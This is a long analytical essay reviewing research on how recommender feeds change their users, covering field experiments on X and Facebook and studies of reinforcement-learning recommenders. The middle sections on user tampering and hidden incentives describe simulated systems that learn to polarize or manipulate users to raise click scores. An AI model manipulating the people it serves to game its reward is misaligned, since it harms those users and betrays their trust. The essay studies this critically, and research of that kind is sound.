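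That goes too far if it means recommendation caused the decline, because the decline also appeared among simulated users who never followed a recommendation. A more likely cause is how these users choose for themselves. They draw 40 percent of the options they consider from items popular with everyone, 40 percent from items they have consumed before, and 20 percent from items new to them. People who choose like this will settle into a routine with or without a recommender. The measure also tracks evenness rather than breadth, so a listener who played a single song all year would count as perfectly even. Finally, the simulation tracks what people consume, which can narrow while their tastes stay just as broad.

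The results for the population as a whole depended heavily on the recommender and the market. One recommender raised concentration on Amazon from 0.71 when users did not rely on it to 0.95 when they relied on it fully, on a scale where 0 means all items sell equally and 1 means a single item takes all sales. In one example, when users relied on this recommender for 80 percent of their choices rather than 20 percent, purchases of coffee, the most popular product, were 36 percent higher and purchases of an electrical outlet were 86 percent lower. Another recommender sent some buyers to niche products, and on Last.fm concentration changed little under most recommenders.

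In these models, repeated recommendation narrows tastes if liking grows with exposure, the catalogue stays fixed and the system always shows the item with the highest score. Boredom, a growing catalogue or deliberately mixing in other items can slow or stop the narrowing. When consumption narrows because simulated people prefer the familiar, the recommender may contribute little to the change.

### Creators who adapt to the ranking

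A growing stock helps only if the new items differ from the old ones, and that depends on the people who make them. Suppose a teacher in Lisbon posts calm ten-minute Portuguese lessons and notices that the app shows a lesson to ten times as many people if it opens with a quarrel between two actors. She may start writing quarrels, or give up and go back to private pupils. Either way, she stops posting calm lessons, so Hanna can't choose new ones even if the company later changes its ranking.

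*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of a Reddit feed, cites research on YouTube creators who change how they make videos to do well in a ranking they do not understand. Theorists have modelled creators who choose their topic, quality or posting frequency. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) finds that even a ranking built purely to satisfy users can make creators less willing to produce, which eventually reduces the platform's engagement as well. According to the model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whole subjects can disappear because, when the audience is small, only very able creators bring in enough for the platform to profit from including them. Creators must be even more able when the platform lacks information that creators and viewers have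 about themselves.

*CHASE* (2026) tested adaptation in a controlled experiment, though with language models in place of human creators. One model ranked documents, a second rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality independently. The ranking model stayed the same for all 20 rounds, but the features it rewarded became a poorer guide to quality. Comparison runs showed that repeated rewriting alone did not explain this. The pattern varied considerably between the six subject areas. Human creators have reputations and limited time, and many care about their subject, so the experiment shows that a fixed ranking can have this effect but does not measure how strong the effect is on any real platform.

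When creators adapt to a ranking, it also becomes harder to tell whose objective the menu serves. Changing the canteen's selection rule would reveal little if the cooks had already dropped every low-salt dish, because the new rule would have none to select. A short test of a different ranking can mislead in the same way, because it ranks items that creators made for the old one.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

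*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a spring 2022 campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform had over 400 million daily users, who on average spent about 1.8 hours a day on it and were served roughly 400 videos.

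The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign and left the rest as a control group. From April 29 to May 6, whenever someone in the campaign group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. Each person could get only one boosted reminder, after which the bonus stopped. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The campaign group's share was not higher because many people were not on the app during those hours and the bonus did not guarantee a place in the feed.

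That week, the campaign group used the app 14.75 percent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. For people who saw one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled and total use rose by 13.5 percent.

The effect outlasted the campaign. The campaign group's late-night use was 6.9 percent above the control group's in the week after the campaign and still 3.6 percent above it eight weeks after. Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, though the difference was only marginally significant in three of those weeks. After that, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

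Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. They suggest that before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so they had few chances to show their interest, as with the Portuguese course that Hanna's feed left out. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they watched, and the system learned from this.

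Their formal model adds a threshold, so the platform changes its recommendations only if its estimate of a user's interest moves by more than a set amount. Suppose a user's real interest in celebrity content is 0.9, the system's estimate is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing provides so little information that the estimate rises only to 0.54, and the recommendations stay the same. The campaign provides enough to raise it to 0.7, so the feed changes, and the new estimate remains after the bonus ends. None of this requires a long-term objective. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the platform's ranking uses the usual weighted predictions of responses.

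In the campaign group's feeds, games rose from 3.9 to about 4.1 percent of recommended videos. Anime and sports also gained share, while books, cars and current affairs lost it. In general, the more often a category had appeared before the campaign in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content, the more it gained. This fits the idea that the system had updated its estimates of these users' tastes. Oddly, though, celebrity entertainment itself gained less than games did, and over the next eight weeks its share was only 0.6 percent higher, in relative terms, than in the control group.

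Luo and colleagues considered several rival explanations. If the clips had persuaded people to enjoy late nights, or had merely been a novelty, the effect should have faded soon after the clips stopped. If they had advertised celebrities, people should have become keener mainly on celebrity-related videos. Instead, users in the campaign group played a slightly larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase did not depend on how closely a category was related to celebrities. The researchers attributed this to better choices of videos within each category.

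The researchers cannot rule out that the friendly clips strengthened people's attachment to the app as a whole. As evidence against this, they note that time spent on live streams, which a separate part of the app supplies, did not change. They also expected the system to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in the expected direction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so they provide little support for the theory.

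Habit is harder to dismiss than Luo and colleagues suggest. They argue that it would make people repeat their old viewing patterns without changing the mix of videos in their feeds. But the ranking depends partly on the time of day, so people who stay up later may see more of what the app tends to show at 2 a.m. That could shift the mix towards games and anime even if the system has learned nothing new about these users. A few late nights could also have strengthened the habit itself, just as it weakened when Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back.

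The experiment is good evidence that a small change to a feed can have effects that outlast it, and the shift in recommendations suggests that the system relearned from what people did. But the experiment does not show that people's tastes changed. In the researchers' model, the user's real interest stays constant and only the system's estimate of it moves. To find out whether tastes had changed too, the platform could have shown both groups the same videos after the campaign and compared what they chose.

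No one asked users whether they were glad of the change. Some may have found videos they enjoyed, and others may only have lost sleep. The platform wanted to get people to bed earlier, but its ranking system used their response to the reminder, like any other viewing, as evidence of what would keep them watching.

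## When changing the user raises the system's score

The sleep reminder changed what people did at night, although the platform's ranking did not reward changing them. Long-horizon training can reward a system for changing its users, because it also counts their later responses.

Stuart Russell popularised this point in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. He argued that a system built to maximise clicks gains by making its users more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) takes up his concern that such a system might choose items to influence a user over the long term, as well as to suit her current interests.

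A recommender system can get more clicks from a user whose interests are easier to predict. Suppose Hanna wants craft videos on half of her evenings and language lessons on the other half, and nothing in the app's data indicates which kind of evening it is. Whichever the app puts first, she clicks half the time. If she lost her interest in languages and wanted crafts every evening, the app could put crafts first and she would click every time, even if she enjoyed crafts no more than she does now.

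Russell argues that changing users can raise the system's score, a logical claim that arithmetic can settle for a given set of assumptions. People often think his argument also shows that the feeds of large platforms have already learned to do this and have made their users more extreme. That is a historical claim, and it depends on what companies trained their systems to maximise and what the systems learned to do.

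### What thirty recommendations can earn

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user leans moderately left and starts with a 0.3 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If his tastes don't change, 30 left-wing posts get 9 clicks on average.

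In the simulation, however, seeing posts from the other side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own. Suppose the system opens with ten right-wing posts. They get just one click, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post to 0.75, the highest value the simulation allows. The remaining 20 posts, all left-wing, then get 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

The size of this rise is illustrative. Kasirzadeh and Evans require only that each opposing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on posts from his own side by a factor that averages more than 1. Whether showing opposing posts first raises the system's score depends on that factor.

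| Factor per opposing post | Chance of clicking on a left-wing post after ten | Total clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.75 (the cap) | 16.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.49 | 10.8 |
| 1.03 | 0.40 | 9.1 |
| 1.02 | 0.37 | 8.3 |

At 1.02, the system would do better to leave him alone and take its 9 clicks.

The length of the run also matters. With the rise to 0.75, the ten right-wing posts earn two fewer clicks than the three that ten left-wing posts would have earned. Each later post then earns 0.45 clicks more than it otherwise would, so the system is ahead from the fifteenth recommendation. A myopic system would never show the right-wing posts, because a right-wing post always has a lower chance of an immediate click than a left-wing one.

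### How a feed can profit through its user

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the process with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters. In the simplest version, a recommendation changes the system's record of what it has offered and what the user has clicked on, and that change determines the reward.

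The paper uses two students to explain what this version of the diagram leaves out. Alice and Bob have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. So the diagram needs another circle for the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. One arrow runs from these interests to the next record, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because reading the article can change them.

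A recommendation can now raise the reward by two routes. It can appeal to the user as she is, which is what the designers want, or it can change her interests so that later recommendations succeed more often. Kasirzadeh and Evans base two definitions of user tampering on the second route:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's later interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so.
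- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second, for example because the change in users that would raise its score never came up during training. Like the canteen test, which changes one rule and keeps the diner and his tastes the same, the second definition relies on a comparison. It removes the effect of recommendations on preferences and keeps the training method the same.

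But the second definition also covers some behaviour that few people would call tampering. Suppose Hanna tires of axe videos if she sees too many, and a long-horizon system spaces them out to keep her interested. The system would have no reason to do this if viewing had no effect on her tastes, so it is tampering with her under the definition, though she may be grateful for the variety. A system meets the definition if its recommendations depend on their effect on the user, whether or not that effect is bad for her.

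Researchers had already studied a related problem called reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the function that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of the proposed solutions don't carry over to feeds. In a feed, the scoring stays the same, with each click earning one point, but the user changes. One solution that could carry over is to score recommendations by how a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts she would respond. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep making recommendations based on her old tastes.

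### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to test whether training would find the strategy. The software keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow each possible recommendation in each situation, and corrects the estimates with experience. Industry mostly uses "deep" versions, which replace the table with a neural network. The researchers chose the plain version because it provably approaches the best available strategy. A deep version might have settled on a harmless strategy even if tampering earned more reward.

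The system saw only how many posts it had offered from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. Nobody told it which way a user leaned or that opposing posts had any lasting effect. Later clicks counted almost as much as early ones, with γ at 0.999. Training drew at random on five simulated users, with these starting chances of a click:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
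|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers then watched the trained system make recommendations to each user 10,000 times. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed the two left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half, it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It treated the right-wing users the same way, with the sides reversed. It also used this strategy on four users who had not been part of the training.

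With the centrist, the system recommended what he liked from the start, without the detour through unpopular posts. He works as a control because, under the simulation's rules, opposing posts affect only users who lean left or right, so the system could not gain by changing him. This is close to the comparison in the second definition, although that one calls for retraining the system in a world without the effect. It is hard to see why the system would have used a quarter of its recommendations on posts that a user rarely clicks on unless it gained by changing that user.

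Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with whichever source has earned the most clicks per post. They find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when this less harmful one earned almost as many clicks. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarizes users a little, and some of its clicks may come from that. The result suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out the detour.

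### Incentives that a training method can hide or reveal

If long-horizon training is what rewards tampering, companies could keep their systems myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined how reliable this is. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A feed can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or who its users are. If moderate readers are hard to predict and a feed drives them away, its predictions become more accurate even though no one's opinions have changed. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

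Krueger and colleagues distinguish several senses of "having an incentive." An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behavior, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A myopic news feed might perform better in the long run by driving moderates away, so the incentive is present, but it stays hidden because the training doesn't factor in which users return. Even after a change of training method reveals the incentive, the system may not pursue it, perhaps because predicting who will leave is too difficult.

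They built small tests to show which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so guessing zero for each is the best it can do without influencing the numbers. But if its guess for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. If each number normally has a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the second from the next step onwards, so the total falls to about 1.25.

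Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step, which pulls the guess back to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. With this addition, many learners kept their guess above 0.5. A few had presumably drifted there by chance and were copied because this made their errors small. The copying therefore rewarded the high guess, even though no learner's own training had. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

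In the second test, an agent plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. With γ at 0, the agent should never cooperate, but population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation. Even plain Q-learning, with no copying, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the benefit of having cooperated before, and its estimates credited that benefit to the present move. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

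In the live tests described earlier, a company keeps whichever myopic ranker brings more people back. This process works much like population-based training, and a ranker may win such a test by changing its users.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step. A learner that guesses above 0.5 is still penalized, but another learner gets the benefit. Its performance falls relative to the others, so the copying stops favoring it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. With small populations and very frequent copying, however, agents in the second test still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The equivalent for a feed would be to assign each user to a different ranker every day, so that no ranker could benefit tomorrow from what it did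 to her today.

The remedy did not work well in a third environment, which imitated a news feed. A simulated user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The user's type then becomes more interested in the topic at the top. Users also return more or less often depending on whether they like that topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually ended up as a single type. Because better predictors might cause more change anyway, Krueger and colleagues compared systems of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, and less change at low accuracy.

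Context swapping may have failed here because the system can change users without lowering its immediate score. In the two tests, the change that raises the score later lowers it at first, so a learner that never receives the later gain is left with only the initial loss. In the news environment, putting a popular topic at the top can raise the score immediately and also make people fonder of that topic. Context swapping removes the later gain but leaves the immediate one. If real feeds are like this, reassigning users every day would stop rankers from gaining by accepting a lower score now to change a user for later, but it would do nothing about the drift described in the previous section.

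### How far ahead the system looks

The choice of horizon affects influence in more than one direction, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluation of what the system does depends on her current state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A feed that learns from clicks always gets its score from the user as she is when she clicks. Over H recommendations, its total is

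R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + … + R(a_H₋₁; θ_H₋₁)

where a₀ is the first recommendation, θ₀ is her state of mind at that point, and R(a₀; θ₀) is her evaluation of that recommendation in that state. Since recommendations can change θ, the system can raise the total by changing who does the evaluating.

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each one after that +100. The system's total is 0 after two recommendations, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob is the best strategy for every horizon longer than two recommendations. If the system has no fixed endpoint and instead discounts future ratings by a factor γ per step, converting him is best whenever γ is above one half.

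Carroll and colleagues argue that judging Bob better off overall, because he suffered once and has been happy ever since, requires treating the scores of the earlier and the later Bob as amounts on a single scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Having the earlier Bob enter a larger negative number to show how much he minded wouldn't help. If he entered −10,000 to prevent the conversion, the later Bob could raise his own numbers to make sure it happened, and neither would have a reason to stop.

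In another example, the system does something that neither version of the person wants. In her original state, a user rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her influenced state, she rates them at 25 and 20, so she prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states. Leaving her alone for ten rounds gives the system a total score of 50. Influencing her in the first nine rounds and leaving her alone in the last gives it 185, because she rates both options higher once she has changed. The same could happen with a feed if a change in its users made them click more on whatever it offered.

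A theorem in the paper generalises the conspiracy example. It covers a simplified world with finitely many situations and actions and no chance events, in which the person can be in either of two states of mind. She starts in θ₀ and moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action, which it is able to reach. Once in θ₁, she can't go back. Let r̄ stand for the average reward per step over an unlimited run. The condition is that, for some strategy π and some positive number ε,

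r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the influencing action, and the maximum covers every strategy π₀ that never changes her. In words, the system can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. If so, then for every long enough horizon, all the best strategies change her.

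The reason is that the loss from changing her occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step. Over enough steps, a steady gain exceeds any fixed loss. The ten right-wing posts earlier worked the same way, with a loss of two clicks and a gain of 0.45 per post.

The theorem's conditions often fit real people badly. Tastes can revert, and the habit in Allcott and colleagues' experiment was already weakening within weeks. A feed would then have to keep giving up some of its score to maintain the change, and might lose more than it gained. The theorem also concerns the best strategy, which training may not find. It sets no limit on how long "long enough" is, so a feed with a horizon of one evening might have no reason to attempt a change that takes a year to raise its score.

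Shortening the system's horizon doesn't always work, because some influence raises the system's score immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. To illustrate, suppose Hanna clicks on an honest headline 50 percent of the time and on a clickbait headline 70 percent of the time. After the clickbait disappoints her, she trusts the app less and clicks on any headline only 20 percent of the time. A myopic system chooses clickbait because 0.7 is more than 0.5. Over ten recommendations, it gets 0.7 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.5 clicks on average, while honest headlines would have gotten 5. A system with a longer horizon would account for the loss of trust and start with honest headlines.

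But lengthening the horizon can create other problems. Getting someone addicted takes many steps, so a myopic system can't learn to do it for the sake of later reward. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore reward the system for addicting users. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence people, and they compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead.

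Carroll and colleagues also define such incentives more broadly than Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy leaves the person different from how they would be if the system did nothing. This includes side effects, as when the best videos for Hanna's immediate enjoyment happen to change her tastes, even though the change doesn't raise the system's score. So finding such an incentive is not enough to show that a system chooses its slates because they change people.

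### Environments built so that influence pays

A sceptic can point out that these results were likely from the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule into their simulation that opposing posts polarize people, then found that a system exploited it. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in their news environment occurs "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's numbers. On this view, the simulations show only that an optimiser will exploit a way to raise its score when researchers have built one in.

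None of the simulations used data from real users, so they can't show whether changing people would raise a real feed's score, or by how much. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulated environment as highly abstracted and acknowledge that it reveals less about how tampering would appear in practice. They based their polarization rule on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. But the simulated rule is much simpler than that finding, and a different rule would have led to a different strategy.

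The objection is weaker against the logical claim, which was conditional. The claim is that if influencing people raises a system's score and training takes account of later rewards, the system can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Testing this requires an environment where influence raises the score. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple because in a complicated environment a system might fail to pursue an incentive only because the problem was too hard. The environment also did not fully determine their results, since the same environment and performance measure produced honest guessing under one training method and manipulation under another.

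These simulations differ from a real feed mainly in how easy the strategy is to find. The simulated recommender had three options and 30 steps, and the change in the user was large enough to see quickly. If ten posts raised a user's chance of clicking from 0.3 to 0.75, an experiment with about 15 users in each of two groups would usually detect the change by normal standards. If they raised it from 0.3 to 0.301, the experiment would need more than 3 million users in each group. A platform with 400 million daily users has enough people for that, but it would also have to find the right ten posts among an enormous number of possible sequences, most of which do nothing useful.

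The training data also limits which strategies a system can find. According to Carroll and colleagues, most reinforcement learning for recommenders uses either logs of past behaviour or simulated users that imitate such logs. Such a system can discover a sequence's effect on people only if an earlier system happened to show people something similar. Elaborate strategies like the three-phase one are therefore less likely, while common sequences with a lasting effect, such as one serial after another, would be much easier to find.

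### What companies have disclosed about long-horizon training

Public evidence about real feeds is patchy and comes mostly from the companies' own engineers. Carroll and colleagues cite Covington, Adams and Sargin as evidence that in 2016 YouTube chose videos by how long they were likely to keep a user watching over a whole session. They also cite a 2019 talk by Chen about reinforcement learning at YouTube, where avoiding clickbait was one reason for trying longer horizons. For short video, they cite a 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues on using reinforcement learning to increase user retention in a "billion scale" recommender.

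Kasirzadeh and Evans say Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems. They cite a 2018 paper on Horizon, Facebook's platform for applying the method, and a 2020 paper on controlling how often the company delivers a product to users. This is weaker evidence about the feed, since a company can use reinforcement learning for many things besides choosing and ordering posts.

What a feed measures may matter more than whether it officially uses reinforcement learning. Suppose an app trains an ordinary prediction model to estimate how many minutes Hanna will spend on the app over the next month if it shows her a given clip. The app then shows the clip with the highest estimate. Although the app makes one choice at a time, and its engineers might well call it myopic, the estimate reflects what happens after the clip, including any change in Hanna.

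Each time the engineers retrain the model, they use logs produced under the latest ranking, so the new estimates reflect how that ranking performs over a month. Choosing the clip with the highest new estimate then improves on that ranking. A standard procedure in reinforcement learning alternates the same two steps, measuring a strategy's long-run results and then improving the strategy. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the estimates are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same ranking as long-horizon training would. They suggest the real horizon of such a feed is the longest horizon of any measure it optimises. By this standard, YouTube's horizon in 2016 was at least a session.

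The paper also gives reasons for caution about how much a system can influence people. Long-run results are hard to predict accurately, and users and content keep changing during retraining. Filtering and re-ranking may also interrupt a strategy that depends on showing items in a particular order. When the paper was written, nobody had measured how much these factors reduce a system's influence.

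Other feeds take long-term use into account only indirectly, through the software that Thorburn and colleagues describe, which adjusts the ranking weights so that more people come back. With perhaps a few dozen weights to adjust, this software could shift a whole feed towards habit-forming material, but it could hardly learn a plan for one user that starts with posts she dislikes.

Some large platforms have thus pursued results beyond the next click since at least 2016, which meets one condition of Russell's historical claim. The disclosures do not show that any of their systems learned to change users because doing so raised their scores. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues treated it as an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies. They rely on engineers' accounts from 2016 to 2023, which can't show how companies were training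 their feeds in 2026.

A system that optimizes only immediate responses can make users more extreme, so evidence that a feed's users became more extreme would not show whether its system ranks items by their effect on later engagement. A company could learn more by training a second ranker on immediate responses alone and comparing what the two rankers recommend to the same users. The differences would show which items ranked higher because of later engagement. Staff would still have to find out why those items raised it, since they could include both a serial that people are glad to follow and a clip that leaves them angrier and easier to predict.

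## What field experiments show about feeds changing people

Researchers outside a platform cannot retrain its ranker, but they can randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups. To show that a feed has changed its users, they have to find a difference between the groups, establish that the ranking caused it, and check that it persists after the ranking is removed. Random assignment establishes the cause, but few studies check whether the difference persists. If Hanna is angry about hospital staffing while her feed is full of clips about it, and calms down within days once they stop, the feed affected her mood but did not change her much.

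A lasting difference may also come from the system's estimates of the user, as may have happened after the sleep reminders. A strict test would therefore return everyone to the same menu before measuring, so that any remaining difference must come from the people.

It also matters whether an experiment measures behaviour, tastes or attitudes. Behaviour is what people do, such as how long they watch and whom they follow. Tastes are what they would pick from the same menu, and attitudes are their judgments of people, policies and events. A feed could change all three without changing a person's ends. Hanna might watch more clips about strikes because the app offers more of them, then come to prefer such clips on any app, then decide that the health minister is incompetent, and still want the same things from life.

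### Seven weeks on X with the algorithm on or off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far, which took place on X in the summer of 2023. X users could switch between two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The "Following" feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The "For you" feed reordered these posts, hid some, and added posts from other accounts.

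The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. The 4,965 people who completed the study spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed. About 85 percent said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment switched some people in each group to the other feed, so the experiment tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

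| Percentage of participants who | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| followed at least one conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

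Turning the algorithm on changed all four figures by statistically significant amounts. It also made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter most to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Turning it off did not significantly change any of these outcomes.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index to avoid picking out lucky results. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Turning it off moved the index 0.02, also in a conservative direction. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for this second estimate, which rules out a reversal close to 0.12 in size. The asymmetry therefore can't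 be explained by one experiment being too small to detect an effect alone.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. The change in attitudes seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison with Democrats.

A browser extension that some participants installed recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33 percent. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, and posts by political activists and entertainers took much of their place. The average post had 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the algorithmic one.

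### How followed accounts could carry the effect forward

Seven weeks of the algorithm can change people's opinions, but removing it doesn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people start following accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is gone. Suppose Hanna's feed shows her an activist who posts angrily about hospital managers, and she follows him. If she later switches to a chronological feed, she will still get his posts every day because she chose to follow him.

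The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. When the researchers had turned the algorithm on, participants were more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, especially those of conservative activists. Turning it off did not significantly change which accounts people followed.

The researchers then looked at each person's chronological feed at the end of the study, regardless of which feed they had been using, to see what people would see if the algorithm were removed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks of the algorithm raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed by 9 percentage points, or 60 percent. A check on the same feeds before the experiment found no such difference. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the estimate uses only the minority of people who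 ran the extension.

The finding shows that a ranking can lastingly change a person's menu through choices the person made freely. It doesn't show that this change explains the lasting attitudes, because nobody assigned the new accounts at random. Gauthier and colleagues also infer persistence by comparing people who were new to the algorithm with long-time users, rather than by turning the algorithm on for a group and then off again.

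Those groups may differ in other ways. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to even out these differences did not change the results much, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

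Attitudes could also last without the followed accounts, because someone who has read a persuasive post about Ukraine doesn't forget it when the feed changes. To separate these explanations, researchers could turn the algorithm on for some weeks, return everyone to the chronological feed, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the new accounts had been sustaining them. If opinions stayed changed in both halves, they had lasted without those accounts.

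### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Until the results from X appeared, the largest experiments had pointed to no political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, the study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December. Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text.

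The researchers moved a random part of this sample from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. After three months, their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party had not changed significantly.

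Two related experiments had similar results. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina, reports that removing most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months reduced the political news they saw and their knowledge of the news, but did not significantly change their attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources did not change attitudes either.

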